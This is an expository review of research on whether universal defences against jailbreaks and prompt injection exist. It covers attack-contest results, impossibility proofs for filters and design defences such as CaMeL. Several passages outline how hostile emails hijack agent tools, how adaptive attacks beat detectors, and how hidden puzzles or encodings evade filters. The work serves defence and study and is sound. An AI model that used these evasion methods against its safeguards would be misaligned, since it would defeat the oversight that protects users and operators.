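# Whether universal defences for AI systems exist, and how to test and build towards them

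## What a universal defence for AI systems would be

An AI system is a model together with the software, tools, data and permissions around it. People attack such systems to get forbidden answers, to steal data through them, or to make them act against their users or operators. A defence is any measure meant to stop such attacks, whether in the model's training, a filter around the model or the design of the whole system. A universal defence would work across attacks, models and uses, and would keep working over time.

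An email assistant that can search an inbox and send mail is an agent, meaning a model that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps. When its owner asks for a summary of the ten newest messages, one of them may come from a stranger who wrote it to make the assistant send an email the owner never asked for. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere built a simulated version of this assistant for a public contest. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 participants made 461,640 attempts on it. To succeed, a hostile email had to reach the model, get past the defences and trigger the sending tool with exactly the right contents. On the hardest level, those contents included a profit forecast from somebody else's message.

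### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The stranger's email is a prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in material an AI system reads that turn the system against its own user. Much of the literature calls this "indirect" prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user is the one misbehaving. For example, the owner of the inbox might want a convincing fraud letter, which the model's developer has forbidden, and keep disguising the request until the model complies.

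*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes jailbreaks from indirect prompt injections by who the attacker is. In a jailbreak it is the system's primary user, while in an indirect prompt injection it is a third party and the primary user is often the victim. People often confuse the two terms, as the software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained, and NIST adds to the confusion by classifying some attacks by the user as "direct prompt injection".

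The two attacks call for different behaviour. Refusal is enough against a jailbreak, because the request is the attack and nobody loses anything legitimate when the model declines. But an email assistant has to ignore the hostile text in the stranger's message and finish the job. If it stopped there, its owner wouldn't find out what the other nine messages say, and anyone able to send an email could stop it from working.

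Recognising an attack in an email is hard partly because ordinary mail is full of instructions. A colleague asking for confirmation by Friday writes much the same kind of sentence as an attacker. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that text classifiers caught only 60–68% of the attacks in their contest. A language model acting as judge caught 99.4%, though persistent participants still got past it with five to six times as many attempts.

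Attackers can also poison training data, for instance by buying web domains that a dataset draws on and replacing the pages. They can alter an image so that a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign. They can also query a model until they have copied it or recovered private text from its training data. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) complain that researchers mostly study these threats in isolation, even though one attack can make another easier. For example, poisoning a model can make it easier to find out whose data it was trained on. Most of the evidence on general defences concerns jailbreaks and prompt injection, and passing those tests would not show that a defence also works against data poisoning or theft.

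### What a test result means

A claim that a defence works needs a threat model, which states who the attackers are, what they want, what they know and what they can access. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test bed for defences against prompt injection, assumes an attacker who can post something the agent will read, such as an email or a hotel review, and who wants the agent to take a specific action that the user did not request. The attacker knows the broad types of defence in use but not which one the target runs, has no access to the model's internals, and learns only whether an attempt succeeded. Participants in the email contest knew much more, because the organisers told them how each defence worked and gave them feedback on every submission, withholding a few details such as the exact name of the tool for sending email. A defence that stops the attacker in *AutoDojo* could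 therefore easily fail against the contest's participants.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of tasks, on which the attacker gets what they want. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated environment of office, banking and travel tasks, counts tasks. It pairs each user request with each attacker goal and reports the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. A rate per attempt can look far more reassuring, even though an attacker can easily send many emails. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes a hundred of them has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

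It also matters whether the attacker can adapt to the defence. A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the defence. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defence, or improves by watching how the system responds. In *AutoDojo*, the adaptive attacker is a second language model. In each of six rounds, it gets a ranked list of earlier attempts, works out why each one succeeded or failed, and writes a new one. Ma and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini behind PIGuard, a detector (a separate model that labels inputs as safe or unsafe). The static attack never succeeded, but the adaptive one succeeded in 28.0% of cases.

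A low success rate for a static attack may not be due to the defence. The same static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence installed, so any added defence would have looked excellent.

A defence can also make a system less useful. An email assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero under any threat model, but it is useless to its owner. Testers therefore also need to measure benign utility, which is how well the system does its legitimate work when nobody is attacking it. Debenedetti and colleagues measure it as the share of users' tasks that the agent completes with no attack present. They also measure utility under attack, which is the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task despite the injection and without harmful side effects. Utility under attack comes closest to what the owner of the inbox wants.

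PIGuard stopped the static attack every time, but Ma and colleagues found that it also cut benign utility by a quarter to a half on every model, because it strips out harmless text that the agent needs. A system can also look secure because it is bad at following instructions of any kind. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models were easier to hijack, and a plausible reason is that the weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task just as they failed at other tasks.

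### Four senses of "universal"

Security researchers use the word "universal" more often for attacks than for defences. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack universal if it works on a range of separate requests, and transferable if it works on models other than the one it was found on. A universal jailbreak is therefore one reusable jailbreak that works on most forbidden requests in a domain. It is much harder to show that a defence is universal, because a single successful attack refutes the claim and no number of failed attacks is enough on its own to establish it. The claim also has four versions, and a defence can satisfy one while failing another.

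A defence that is universal across attacks stops anything an attacker writes, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. A defence can work across many models without meeting this standard. PIGuard cut the static attack's success rate to 0.0% on all five models that Ma and colleagues tested, but a rewritten attack still got through. Models trained to resist attacks can also fail when the attacks change. Meta SecAlign, which was trained to resist prompt injection, had kept attack success rates below 5% on earlier benchmarks, but 32% of attacks succeeded when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their contest against it.

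Universality across models means that the same measure protects any model used in the system. Training one model to resist attacks does not protect the next one. A filter can be moved between models, but how well it works still depends on the model behind it. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack succeeded in 28.0% of cases on GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it would be misleading to quote either figure as a result for PIGuard alone.

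A universal defence has to work across uses, which involve different jobs, tools and data. CaMeL, a design that tracks where each piece of information came from and restricts what untrusted text can influence, is close to general across attacks but not across uses. Its rules do not depend on how text is phrased, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording as long as the rules are correct. But of the ten defences in *AutoDojo*, it reduced benign utility the most on four of the five models, so many ordinary jobs stop working under it. Even one tool can have uses that differ in risk. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had spelled out the action and its details, and in 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever some document said. "Summarise my mail" and "deal with my mail" are therefore different uses, and the owner learns little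 about one by testing the other. Attacks transfer between uses rather well. Using attacks that people had devised for email, Abdelnabi and colleagues got success rates of 37% on a simple coding agent and 28–45% on file-management tasks.

Tests are worst at showing whether a defence is universal over time. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an evaluation measures a model's weaknesses at one moment, and that the result may change when new attacks appear or the model improves. The organisers of the email contest tried to account for this by running a second phase, in which they strengthened the defences and blocked the attacks from the first phase along with paraphrases of them. Fewer attacks succeeded in the second phase, but participants also made only about a quarter as many attempts, and some still got through. A blocklist like this can protect any model against known attacks but is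 much less useful against new ones.

### The fix for SQL injection, and why it does not carry over

Ordinary computing has a nearly universal defence against one class of attack, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a website looks up an account balance by pasting whatever name the visitor typed into a ready-made SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the command does, and so read or delete other people's records. Many developers respond by removing suspicious characters from the input, but *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert to software makers from CISA and the FBI, calls this technique brittle and often easy to bypass.

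Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, and OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide for programmers, gives an example. The programmer writes the whole command first, with a placeholder for the customer's name, and passes in the name separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed only as a name. If it contains SQL, the database looks for a customer who is literally called that and finds nobody. Nobody has to recognise an attack, so it makes no difference how cleverly the visitor has written one.

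For this one flaw, the parameterised query works across attacks and in practically all programming languages. It has also remained effective over time; the MySQL database has had it since 2004. It doesn't cover every use, because a placeholder cannot stand for the name of a table or column, or for a sort order. In those cases, OWASP tells programmers to use a list of permitted values or redesign the query. It also protects only programs that use it. Twenty years after MySQL adopted it, CISA and the FBI issued their alert because a campaign had exploited this flaw to hit thousands of organisations.

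Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection because data and instructions reach a language model through one channel, much as they do in a carelessly built SQL command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), accepts that the two look alike. But he calls the comparison dangerous because it leads security staff to expect a similar fix.

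David C's argument starts from how databases and language models work. A database engine executes commands and stores or looks up data. It already handles the two differently, and a parameterised query enforces that distinction. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. The developer's instructions, the owner's request and the stranger's email all arrive as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the model's machinery treats some as commands and others as data. He therefore sees detecting attacks, marking the data, and training the model to favour some instructions over others as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology does not have.

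Developers label each stretch of text with special markers that show whether it comes from the developer, the user or a tool such as the inbox, and they train the model to rank these sources. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how those labels affect the model's internal activity. They trained a simple classifier on that activity, using identical passages wrapped in different markers so that it could learn only the effect of the markers. Then they gave the model a conversation marked entirely as user text, part of which was written in the style of the model's own reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, the classifier put the probability that this part was the model's own reasoning at 85% on average, the same as when the labels were correct, so the style had overridden the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the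 success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion between roles to 70% where it measured the most. An agent can therefore give an email that sounds like its owner some of the owner's authority, whatever marker surrounds the email.

David C's "inherently" may be a little strong, since engineers can change how a model handles instructions and data. A language model begins by turning each token into a list of numbers, and *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) applies a fixed rotation to those numbers for every token of data, so the same word enters the model in one form as an instruction and in another as data. Averaged over several models, the attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of hidden-instruction attacks, and from 45% to 36% on another. The models were small and had no security training, so better results are probably possible. But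 the rotation only labels the data reliably. The same learned machinery still processes both kinds of text, and training determines how the model uses the label, whereas a database never parses the data in a parameterised query as commands.

David C prefers to think of a language model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. He argues that engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model will stay confusable. Its owners should therefore work on making attacks rarer and less harmful, and should not use a model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He offers this as an engineer's judgement rather than a mathematical proof, and says there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

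The judgement also concerns only the model, which is one part of a system. David C puts most weight on ordinary code that limits what the system can do, including designs that keep commands and data apart outside the model. He repeats a simple rule from an online exchange between two developers, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The owner of an email account would not let a stranger send mail from it, so under this rule an assistant that is reading a stranger's message cannot send mail either. An instruction hidden in the message then cannot make the assistant send mail, but the assistant also cannot reply to the message.

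## Mathematical arguments that no defence can stop every attack

David C's view that prompt injection may never have a complete fix is an engineer's judgement. Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that every defence must fail somewhere. Most of their theorems hold, but they cover fewer defences than the papers' titles suggest. NIST has publicised one argument whose conclusion about attacks does not follow from its theorem.

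### Vassilev's argument from incompleteness

Apostol Vassilev, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), argues that no set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. Vassilev works at NIST and is the first author of its taxonomy of attacks. The final version of the paper appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May (Vassilev, 2026). The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. It uses Gregory Chaitin's later form of the theorem, which is about the shortest program that prints a given text. A very short program can print a million copies of one letter, but a program that prints a million random letters has to be about as long as the text, because it must contain the letters.

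Vassilev begins with a policy that determines which prompts a system must block. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. The proof also uses a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the program can verify.

Let n be a large number, say a million. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one text. So infinitely many of the forbidden prompts can be printed only by programs longer than n bits. Suppose the checker accepted a proof that even one particular prompt has this property. Then somebody could write a program that searches through prompts and possible proofs in order of length, and prints the first prompt whose proof the checker accepts. That program has to contain n, which takes about 20 bits when n is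 a million, plus some instructions whose length does not depend on n. If n is large enough, the program is much shorter than n bits, yet it prints a prompt that has been proved to need a program longer than n bits. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts such a proof, even though infinitely many prompts have the property.

This is Chaitin's theorem, and it is correct. Vassilev concludes from it that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy", which is a different claim. Nobody can prove that a certain prompt has no short program, but a filter doesn't need such a proof. It only has to determine whether the prompt is forbidden, and even a very complex prompt can be easy to recognise as forbidden.

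The theorem applies even to filters that no prompt can evade, such as one that blocks every prompt. For a less trivial example, suppose the policy forbids every prompt containing the word "explosive", and the filter searches for that word. This would be a poor policy, but the filter enforces it perfectly. It blocks all of the infinitely many forbidden prompts, including the many whose complexity nobody can prove, and passes everything else.

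The preprint's definitions also create problems for its argument. Vassilev takes the complex prompt from the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so by definition the policy blocks it. The search program also has to go through the forbidden prompts of each length, so it must be able to compute which prompts are forbidden. A program that could do that would already be a perfect filter. To reach Vassilev's conclusion, one would have to show that some forbidden prompts cannot be proved to be forbidden, and this holds for only some policies.

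Real systems limit the length of a prompt, so Vassilev gives a second version for finite context windows (the context window is how much text a model can take in at once). If short programs can print all the forbidden prompts, the statement about complexity is false for every one of them, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker rightly never accepts it. But the theorem was supposed to establish that the checker misses a true statement, and in this case there is no true statement to miss. If short programs can't print them all, the search argument works as before, with the same gap between complexity and evasion. A length limit also makes the number of forbidden prompts finite, so a complete list of them would in principle be a perfect filter, but nobody could compile one. Vassilev points out that some context windows hold a library shelf's worth of text and that Earth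 doesn't have enough resources to test every string that fits, which matters more to a defender than the theorem does.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a criticism of the proof. NIST announced the article in June 2026 as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust. It also recommended changing how organisations run AI systems, with red teams (who attack a system on its owner's behalf) constantly searching for prompts that break it, developers updating the guardrails against each new prompt the red teams find, and operators ready to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

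This advice is sensible even without Gödel's results, because people can disguise a request in more ways than anyone can test, and blocking known disguises makes attackers look for new ones.

### The defence trilemma

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) considers a rewriter, a program that receives each prompt before the model does and may replace it with a different one. The paper proves that no rewriter can do three things at once: turn similar prompts into similar prompts (continuity), leave safe prompts unchanged, and always output a safe prompt (completeness). The proof assumes that the possible prompts form a connected space, with no gaps between regions, that some prompts are safe and some unsafe, and that risk changes smoothly from prompt to prompt.

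A small example shows most of the proof. Let every prompt be a point on the line from 0 to 1, let its position be its risk, and call it safe if its risk is below 0.5. The rewriter must leave every safe prompt unchanged, including those at 0.49, 0.4999 and arbitrarily close to 0.5. If it moved 0.5 to 0.3, it would send two almost identical prompts to points almost 0.2 apart, which a continuous rewriter cannot do. So 0.5 must also stay where it is, and it reaches the model with a risk that is not below the threshold. By the same argument, any continuous rewriter that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must also leave the edge of the safe region unchanged, and in a connected space that edge always exists.

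The guaranteed failure can be tiny. For example, a rewriter could reflect every score above 0.5 back across that threshold, so that 0.6 becomes 0.4 and 0.9 becomes 0.1. This rewriter is continuous, leaves safe prompts alone, and fails only on the prompt at exactly 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that such a failure is harmless if the system behaves acceptably at the threshold, so a developer could set the threshold slightly below the point where real harm starts.

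They also prove stronger results from stronger assumptions. If risk changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the rewriter increases the distance between prompts by at most a factor of K, then a prompt at distance d from the stuck point keeps a risk of at least 0.5 − LKd after rewriting. For example, if L and K are both 1, the rewriter can lower the risk of a prompt at distance 0.1 from 0.6 to 0.4, but no lower. This limits the safety margin but doesn't show that any harmful prompt gets through. For a whole region of prompts to stay unsafe, risk has to rise faster towards that region than the rewriter can lower it. That can happen when the rewriter moves prompts in a direction in which risk barely changes.

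Bhatt and colleagues tested this last result on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They scored its behaviour on a grid of prompts that varied in how indirect the request was and how much authority it claimed. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were above the threshold. They then simulated a smooth rewriter that pushed prompts almost at right angles to the direction of falling risk. The theorem predicted that three particular cells would stay unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others. But this outcome depends heavily on continuity. When the simulated defence could jump to a safe cell up to eight steps away, no cell stayed unsafe. The theorem does not rule out such jumps, because they are discontinuous.

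Prompts are strings of words, and no text lies halfway between two texts that differ in one word. Bhatt and colleagues address this in two ways. First, they show that any finite set of measured risks fits into some smooth landscape where the theorem holds. However, the stuck point in that landscape may lie between real prompts, where nobody can type it. Second, they prove a version for finite sets of prompts, in which a complete rewriter that leaves safe prompts alone must send at least two different prompts to the same result. A working defence would do this anyway. A rewriter that replaces every harmful prompt with one harmless sentence loses information about what the attacker wrote, but it still leaves safe prompts intact. They acknowledge that this loss is how the defence works rather than a fault in it.

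They checked the theory in Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step, so the conclusions do follow from the premises. The premises leave out most defences in use. By the authors' own list, the theorem does not cover:

- training the model to resist attacks, or changing its architecture
- blocklists, and detectors that give a hard yes or no
- filters on the model's output
- combinations of several defences, systems that reject or redirect a prompt, and thresholds that adapt
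- review by a person

This is hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, which includes classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences with the structure it studies. A detector such as PIGuard can jump from one verdict to the other at the threshold. The trilemma gives no reason to expect such a detector to fail, though it may fail for many other reasons.

### Policies that no program can enforce exactly

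A better way to reach a conclusion like Vassilev's is to show that a particular policy is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. The classic example of undecidability is Alan Turing's halting problem. No program can correctly determine, for every program it is given, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of result to filters that judge code by what it would do. Suppose a model writes a program that runs a calculation and then deletes the user's files. The program is harmful only if the calculation ends. A filter that judged all such programs correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The paper relies on a general form of this argument, Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide whether an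 arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

They concede that the theorem "does not technically apply" to real systems, because computers have limited memory and models read and write texts of limited length. They still expect the difficulty to show up in practice, and point to malware detection, where people have long struggled to tell from a program's code what it will do.

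Another argument, for texts of limited length, concerns encoded outputs. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible encoding a user describes, and that the user may know how to reverse an encoding the filter has no information about. It also assumes that a forbidden text stays forbidden in encoded form if the reader can decode it. For any harmless output, such as "Good morning", some encoding turns a forbidden text into exactly those words. The user might know that encoding, so the filter has to forbid "Good morning" as well. The same applies to every other output, so the policy must forbid either every output or none.

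The reasoning is valid, but its conclusion is too broad to be a good guide to practice. Somebody with a codebook in which "Good morning" stands for a dangerous recipe already has the recipe. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, a real attacker has to choose the encoding without knowing the text it will hide. The encoded text will often look strange, and a filter could refuse text it cannot interpret, though it would then also refuse some legitimate requests for encoded text. The argument still shows that a filter that examines only the output may lack the information needed to judge it.

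Glukhov and colleagues raise a last objection to filters that does not depend on undecidability. A user can ask for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and then combine them into something harmful. A filter that judges one output at a time can be right about every piece and still fail to prevent the harm. The researchers therefore want developers to treat misuse as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring, as well as a text classification problem.

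Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, state more precisely what undecidability implies. They call a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Their main theorem is that if a model can produce every finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable. If a program decides the policy, it can serve as the filter. Conversely, since the model can produce every text, an exact filter must classify every text correctly, so it decides the policy.

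When the policy is undecidable, every filter is wrong about infinitely many texts. Those errors need not be successful attacks, because a filter that blocks everything is wrong only about permitted texts. The theorem shows that no filter can block every forbidden text without also blocking some permitted ones. This is a limit on combining security with usefulness, and it doesn't imply that some attack always gets through.

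Amer and colleagues then work out which policies fall on which side. The table gives their main cases.

| What the policy forbids | Is exact enforcement possible? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs containing a phrase from a fixed list | Yes | A simple program can search for the phrases |
| False statements of arithmetic | No | By Gödel's theorem, no program can list all the true ones |
| Programs that would ever take a harmful action, judged from their code | No | A filter would have to solve the halting problem |
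| Programs that take a harmful action within a set number of steps | Yes | The filter can run the program for that many steps |
| Messages that would lead a perfect follower of instructions to do harm | No | A message can contain any program |
| A listed action by a program that is already running | Yes | A monitor can stop the program just before it acts |
| Delivery, by a running program, of a text that an undecidable policy forbids | No | The monitor would have to judge the text |
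| Anything at all, if outputs have a maximum length | Yes, in principle | The number of possible outputs is finite |

The last row conflicts with reading Vassilev's finite version as a proof that no filter can work. But it helps little in practice, because Amer and colleagues show that for an undecidable policy no general method produces the right filter for each maximum length, and even a filter that exists may be impractical to build or run.

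The perfect follower of instructions is also an idealisation, since it carries out every program in a message exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Amer and colleagues caution that an agent does not fit this description merely because it reads documents, and that their result is not a theorem about persuading people. The result does not prove that prompt injection has no solution.

No filter can always tell from a program's code whether the program will ever email a stranger, but a monitor watching it run can stop it when it tries to. This works for an agent only if somebody has listed the harmful actions in advance and the monitor can see and stop every action. It fails when an allowed action causes the harm, as when an assistant sends false or confidential information to a permitted colleague. Within those limits the guarantee is exact, which is why several defences built into a system's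 design control actions rather than text.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A perfect filter that exists in principle may still take too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies a filter that is much faster than the model it protects. Operators have good reason to want such a filter, since checking a prompt should take less computation than answering it. The paper adds that if a filter were as powerful as the model, somebody would have to make sure that the filter itself was safe.

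The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. One person can make such a puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs at least a certain amount of computing time to solve it, even with many computers working in parallel. In the best-known design, the solver squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by N, the product of two large primes. The solver has to do the squarings one after another, but the puzzle's maker knows the two primes and can use them to find the answer with far less computation. The security of this design depends on an assumption about how hard the calculation is, and much of cryptography depends on similar assumptions.

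Ball and colleagues imagine a simple program that writes innocent prompts by choosing at random among likely next words. They replace the random choices with an encrypted harmful request and a puzzle whose solution is the decryption key. Because the encrypted material also looks random, the resulting prompt reads like an innocent one. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and carry it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model can neither solve the puzzle nor detect that the prompt contains one.

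The theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts for which every fast filter fails. The proof uses a model built to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds, and the paper concedes that this behaviour may be contrived. An ordinary assistant given a prompt with a hidden puzzle would presumably just answer the innocent question. So the result rules out a fast filter that works for every possible model, but it leaves open how well a given filter protects a given model.

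They defend the construction by pointing to cryptography, where weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real losses. Their example is a 2016 attack on smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), in which someone stole more than $60 million through a flaw people had considered a theoretical edge case. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't show how likely this particular weakness is.

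Contrived behaviour is easier to imagine if the model helps the attacker, for instance because somebody tampered with its training. Ball and colleagues prove that if the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a filter slower than the model can fail, as long as the filter runs in polynomial time, which roughly means any time feasible in practice. The proof needs only the weaker assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. They prove something similar for a model with a public key, assuming that public-key encryption is secure.

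Output filters check a model's answer instead of the prompt, so they can catch a dangerous recipe before anyone uses it. Ball and colleagues agree that such filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, but they prove that filtering can fail when it is not. They construct a model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the model's harmful outputs from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. In their construction, whether an output is harmful depends on the solution to a puzzle hidden in it. Their closest everyday example is a long business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of customer, where a reader might not notice the damage until somebody carries out the plan.

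The authors conclude that filters outside the model cannot ensure safety on their own. The theorems support this conclusion for the worst case, in which nobody can inspect or trust the model. They do not cover defences that change the model's training or read its internal activity.

### Whether an attacker can find the attack

All these theorems concern whether a failure exists. An operator also needs to know whether an attacker can find it with a realistic amount of effort, because a failure can exist yet be too hard to find. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any fixed pattern of ordinary use, some filter blocks every forbidden output while blocking permitted ones as rarely as one likes. The filter passes a finite list of common harmless outputs and blocks everything else. No general method can compile the right list when the policy is undecidable, but the result means that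 undecidability sets no minimum error rate for ordinary users.

Unlike ordinary users, attackers look for the filter's mistakes on purpose. Amer and colleagues put a lower bound on the expected loss per use by multiplying the share of uses that come from attackers, the chance that an attacker gets something forbidden past the filter, and the damage that results. Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time and causes £1 million of damage with each success. The average loss is then at least £50 per use, however accurate the filter is for everyone else. When no filter can enforce a policy exactly, Amer and colleagues recommend that the requirement state a tolerated error rate under a threat model, which specifies the kind of use and the adversary.

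Testing can estimate how hard an attack is to find, but it cannot show that none exists. In *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Kang and Kim (2026) trace this to a difference in logical form, which the symbols in their title denote. To claim that a program has an exploit is to claim that at least one input makes it do something it must never do, while the claim that it has none is about every possible input.

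One analysis covers a search in which an AI proposes exploits and a computer tries each one. If the search stops after a set number of attempts, every exploit it reports is real, but it will miss the exploits in infinitely many programs, however good the AI is. If it never has to stop and eventually tries every input, it will find an exploit in any program that has one, but it will run for ever on a safe program.

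These limits apply to methods meant to work for every program. Engineers can still prove that a particular program is safe, and they have done so for the core of an operating system. Kang and Kim regard a proof as the only way to be certain, but add that it moves the remaining risk elsewhere rather than removing it. It is hard even to state what one would want to prove about a language model that has to interpret ordinary English.

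In Kang and Kim's analysis, a better AI changes only the order in which the search tries its candidates. This doesn't affect what is possible in theory, but it can make a large difference to an attacker, who must spend effort on every attempt. In the email contest, persistent participants needed many more attempts against the language model that acted as judge. That is a real gain, but it may barely slow someone who can send attacks automatically. Only tests on deployed systems can show how much effort an attack takes.

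A defender can therefore reach NIST's goal of making attacks too expensive and later fall short of it. Even if nobody has changed the system, attackers who get a better model may find in an afternoon attacks that used to take them months.

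## Defences built into a system's design, and what they guarantee

Some defences assume that some attacker will fool the model, so they limit what the system can do afterwards instead of trying to recognise hostile text. David C's rule about privileges is one of them, but an email assistant that follows it strictly cannot answer a stranger. Researchers have proposed designs that keep the assistant more useful, and Willison (2025) reviews a catalogue of them in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Much of the recent work builds on CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

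### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL grew out of a proposal by Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, to divide an assistant between two language models. A privileged model takes the owner's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads emails and other untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model never receives the quarantined model's output and refers to it only by a variable name.

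*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a weakness that the DeepMind researchers found in this split. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and text hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker, even though it never read the hidden text.

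CaMeL therefore controls the data as well as the plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), who extend CaMeL in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, using only the owner's request. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it and the interpreter stores the reply as a variable. Each variable has a label recording where it came from and who may read it, and anything computed from the variable inherits the label. Before every tool call, a policy written in ordinary Python checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

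Suppose the owner of the inbox asks for a summary of the ten newest messages, and one of them tells the assistant to send somebody's profit forecast to a stranger. The privileged model receives only the owner's request. It writes a program that fetches the ten messages, passes them to the quarantined model and shows the owner the reply. The quarantined model reads the hostile message and may well follow it, but it can only write text, which the interpreter stores as the summary. The program has no step that sends mail, so the attack fails before any policy applies.

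Policies matter when the plan includes sending email. If the owner asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder, the address is labelled as coming from an untrusted message. A policy that allows email only to trusted recipients will then block the reminder or require the owner to approve the address. If the owner wants the summary sent to their manager, the stranger cannot change the recipient but might get the quarantined model to copy the profit forecast into the summary. The summary is then labelled as readable only by people allowed to read the forecast, and a policy that checks this label blocks the email unless the manager is one of them.

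The protection that comes from the plan alone is called control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as keeping the agent's tool calls within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but it cannot add a new one.

### Information-flow control

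CaMeL's labels come from information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft apply it to agents more generally in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Each piece of data gets an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists its permitted readers. A result that draws on several pieces of data is trusted only if every piece is trusted, and only people on every piece's list may read it. If Alice, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

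Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input a language model used, so its output normally gets the combined label of everything it read. This is safe but crude, because a summary of ten messages from ten people may go only to someone who was allowed to read all ten, often just the owner. The policy that stopped the profit forecast would then also stop an honest summary from reaching the manager.

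Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows an agent to take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted has influenced it. The second allows an agent to send information through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is permitted to read that information. The second policy alone doesn't prevent a hostile email from triggering a message, but it limits what the message can reveal.

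FIDES chooses one step at a time, like an ordinary agent, instead of writing the whole plan in advance. When a tool result would make the conversation's label stricter, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can open the variable, but the conversation then takes on the result's label, and the policy may block later actions.

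FIDES also offers a compromise for tasks where the next step depends on what an email contains. For example, to check whether any message proposes a meeting, the planning model can query a quarantined model that returns only yes or no. An attacker can force the wrong answer but cannot fit an instruction into it, so a policy may let the agent act on the answer. Costa and colleagues did not test this option.

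### What the proofs cover

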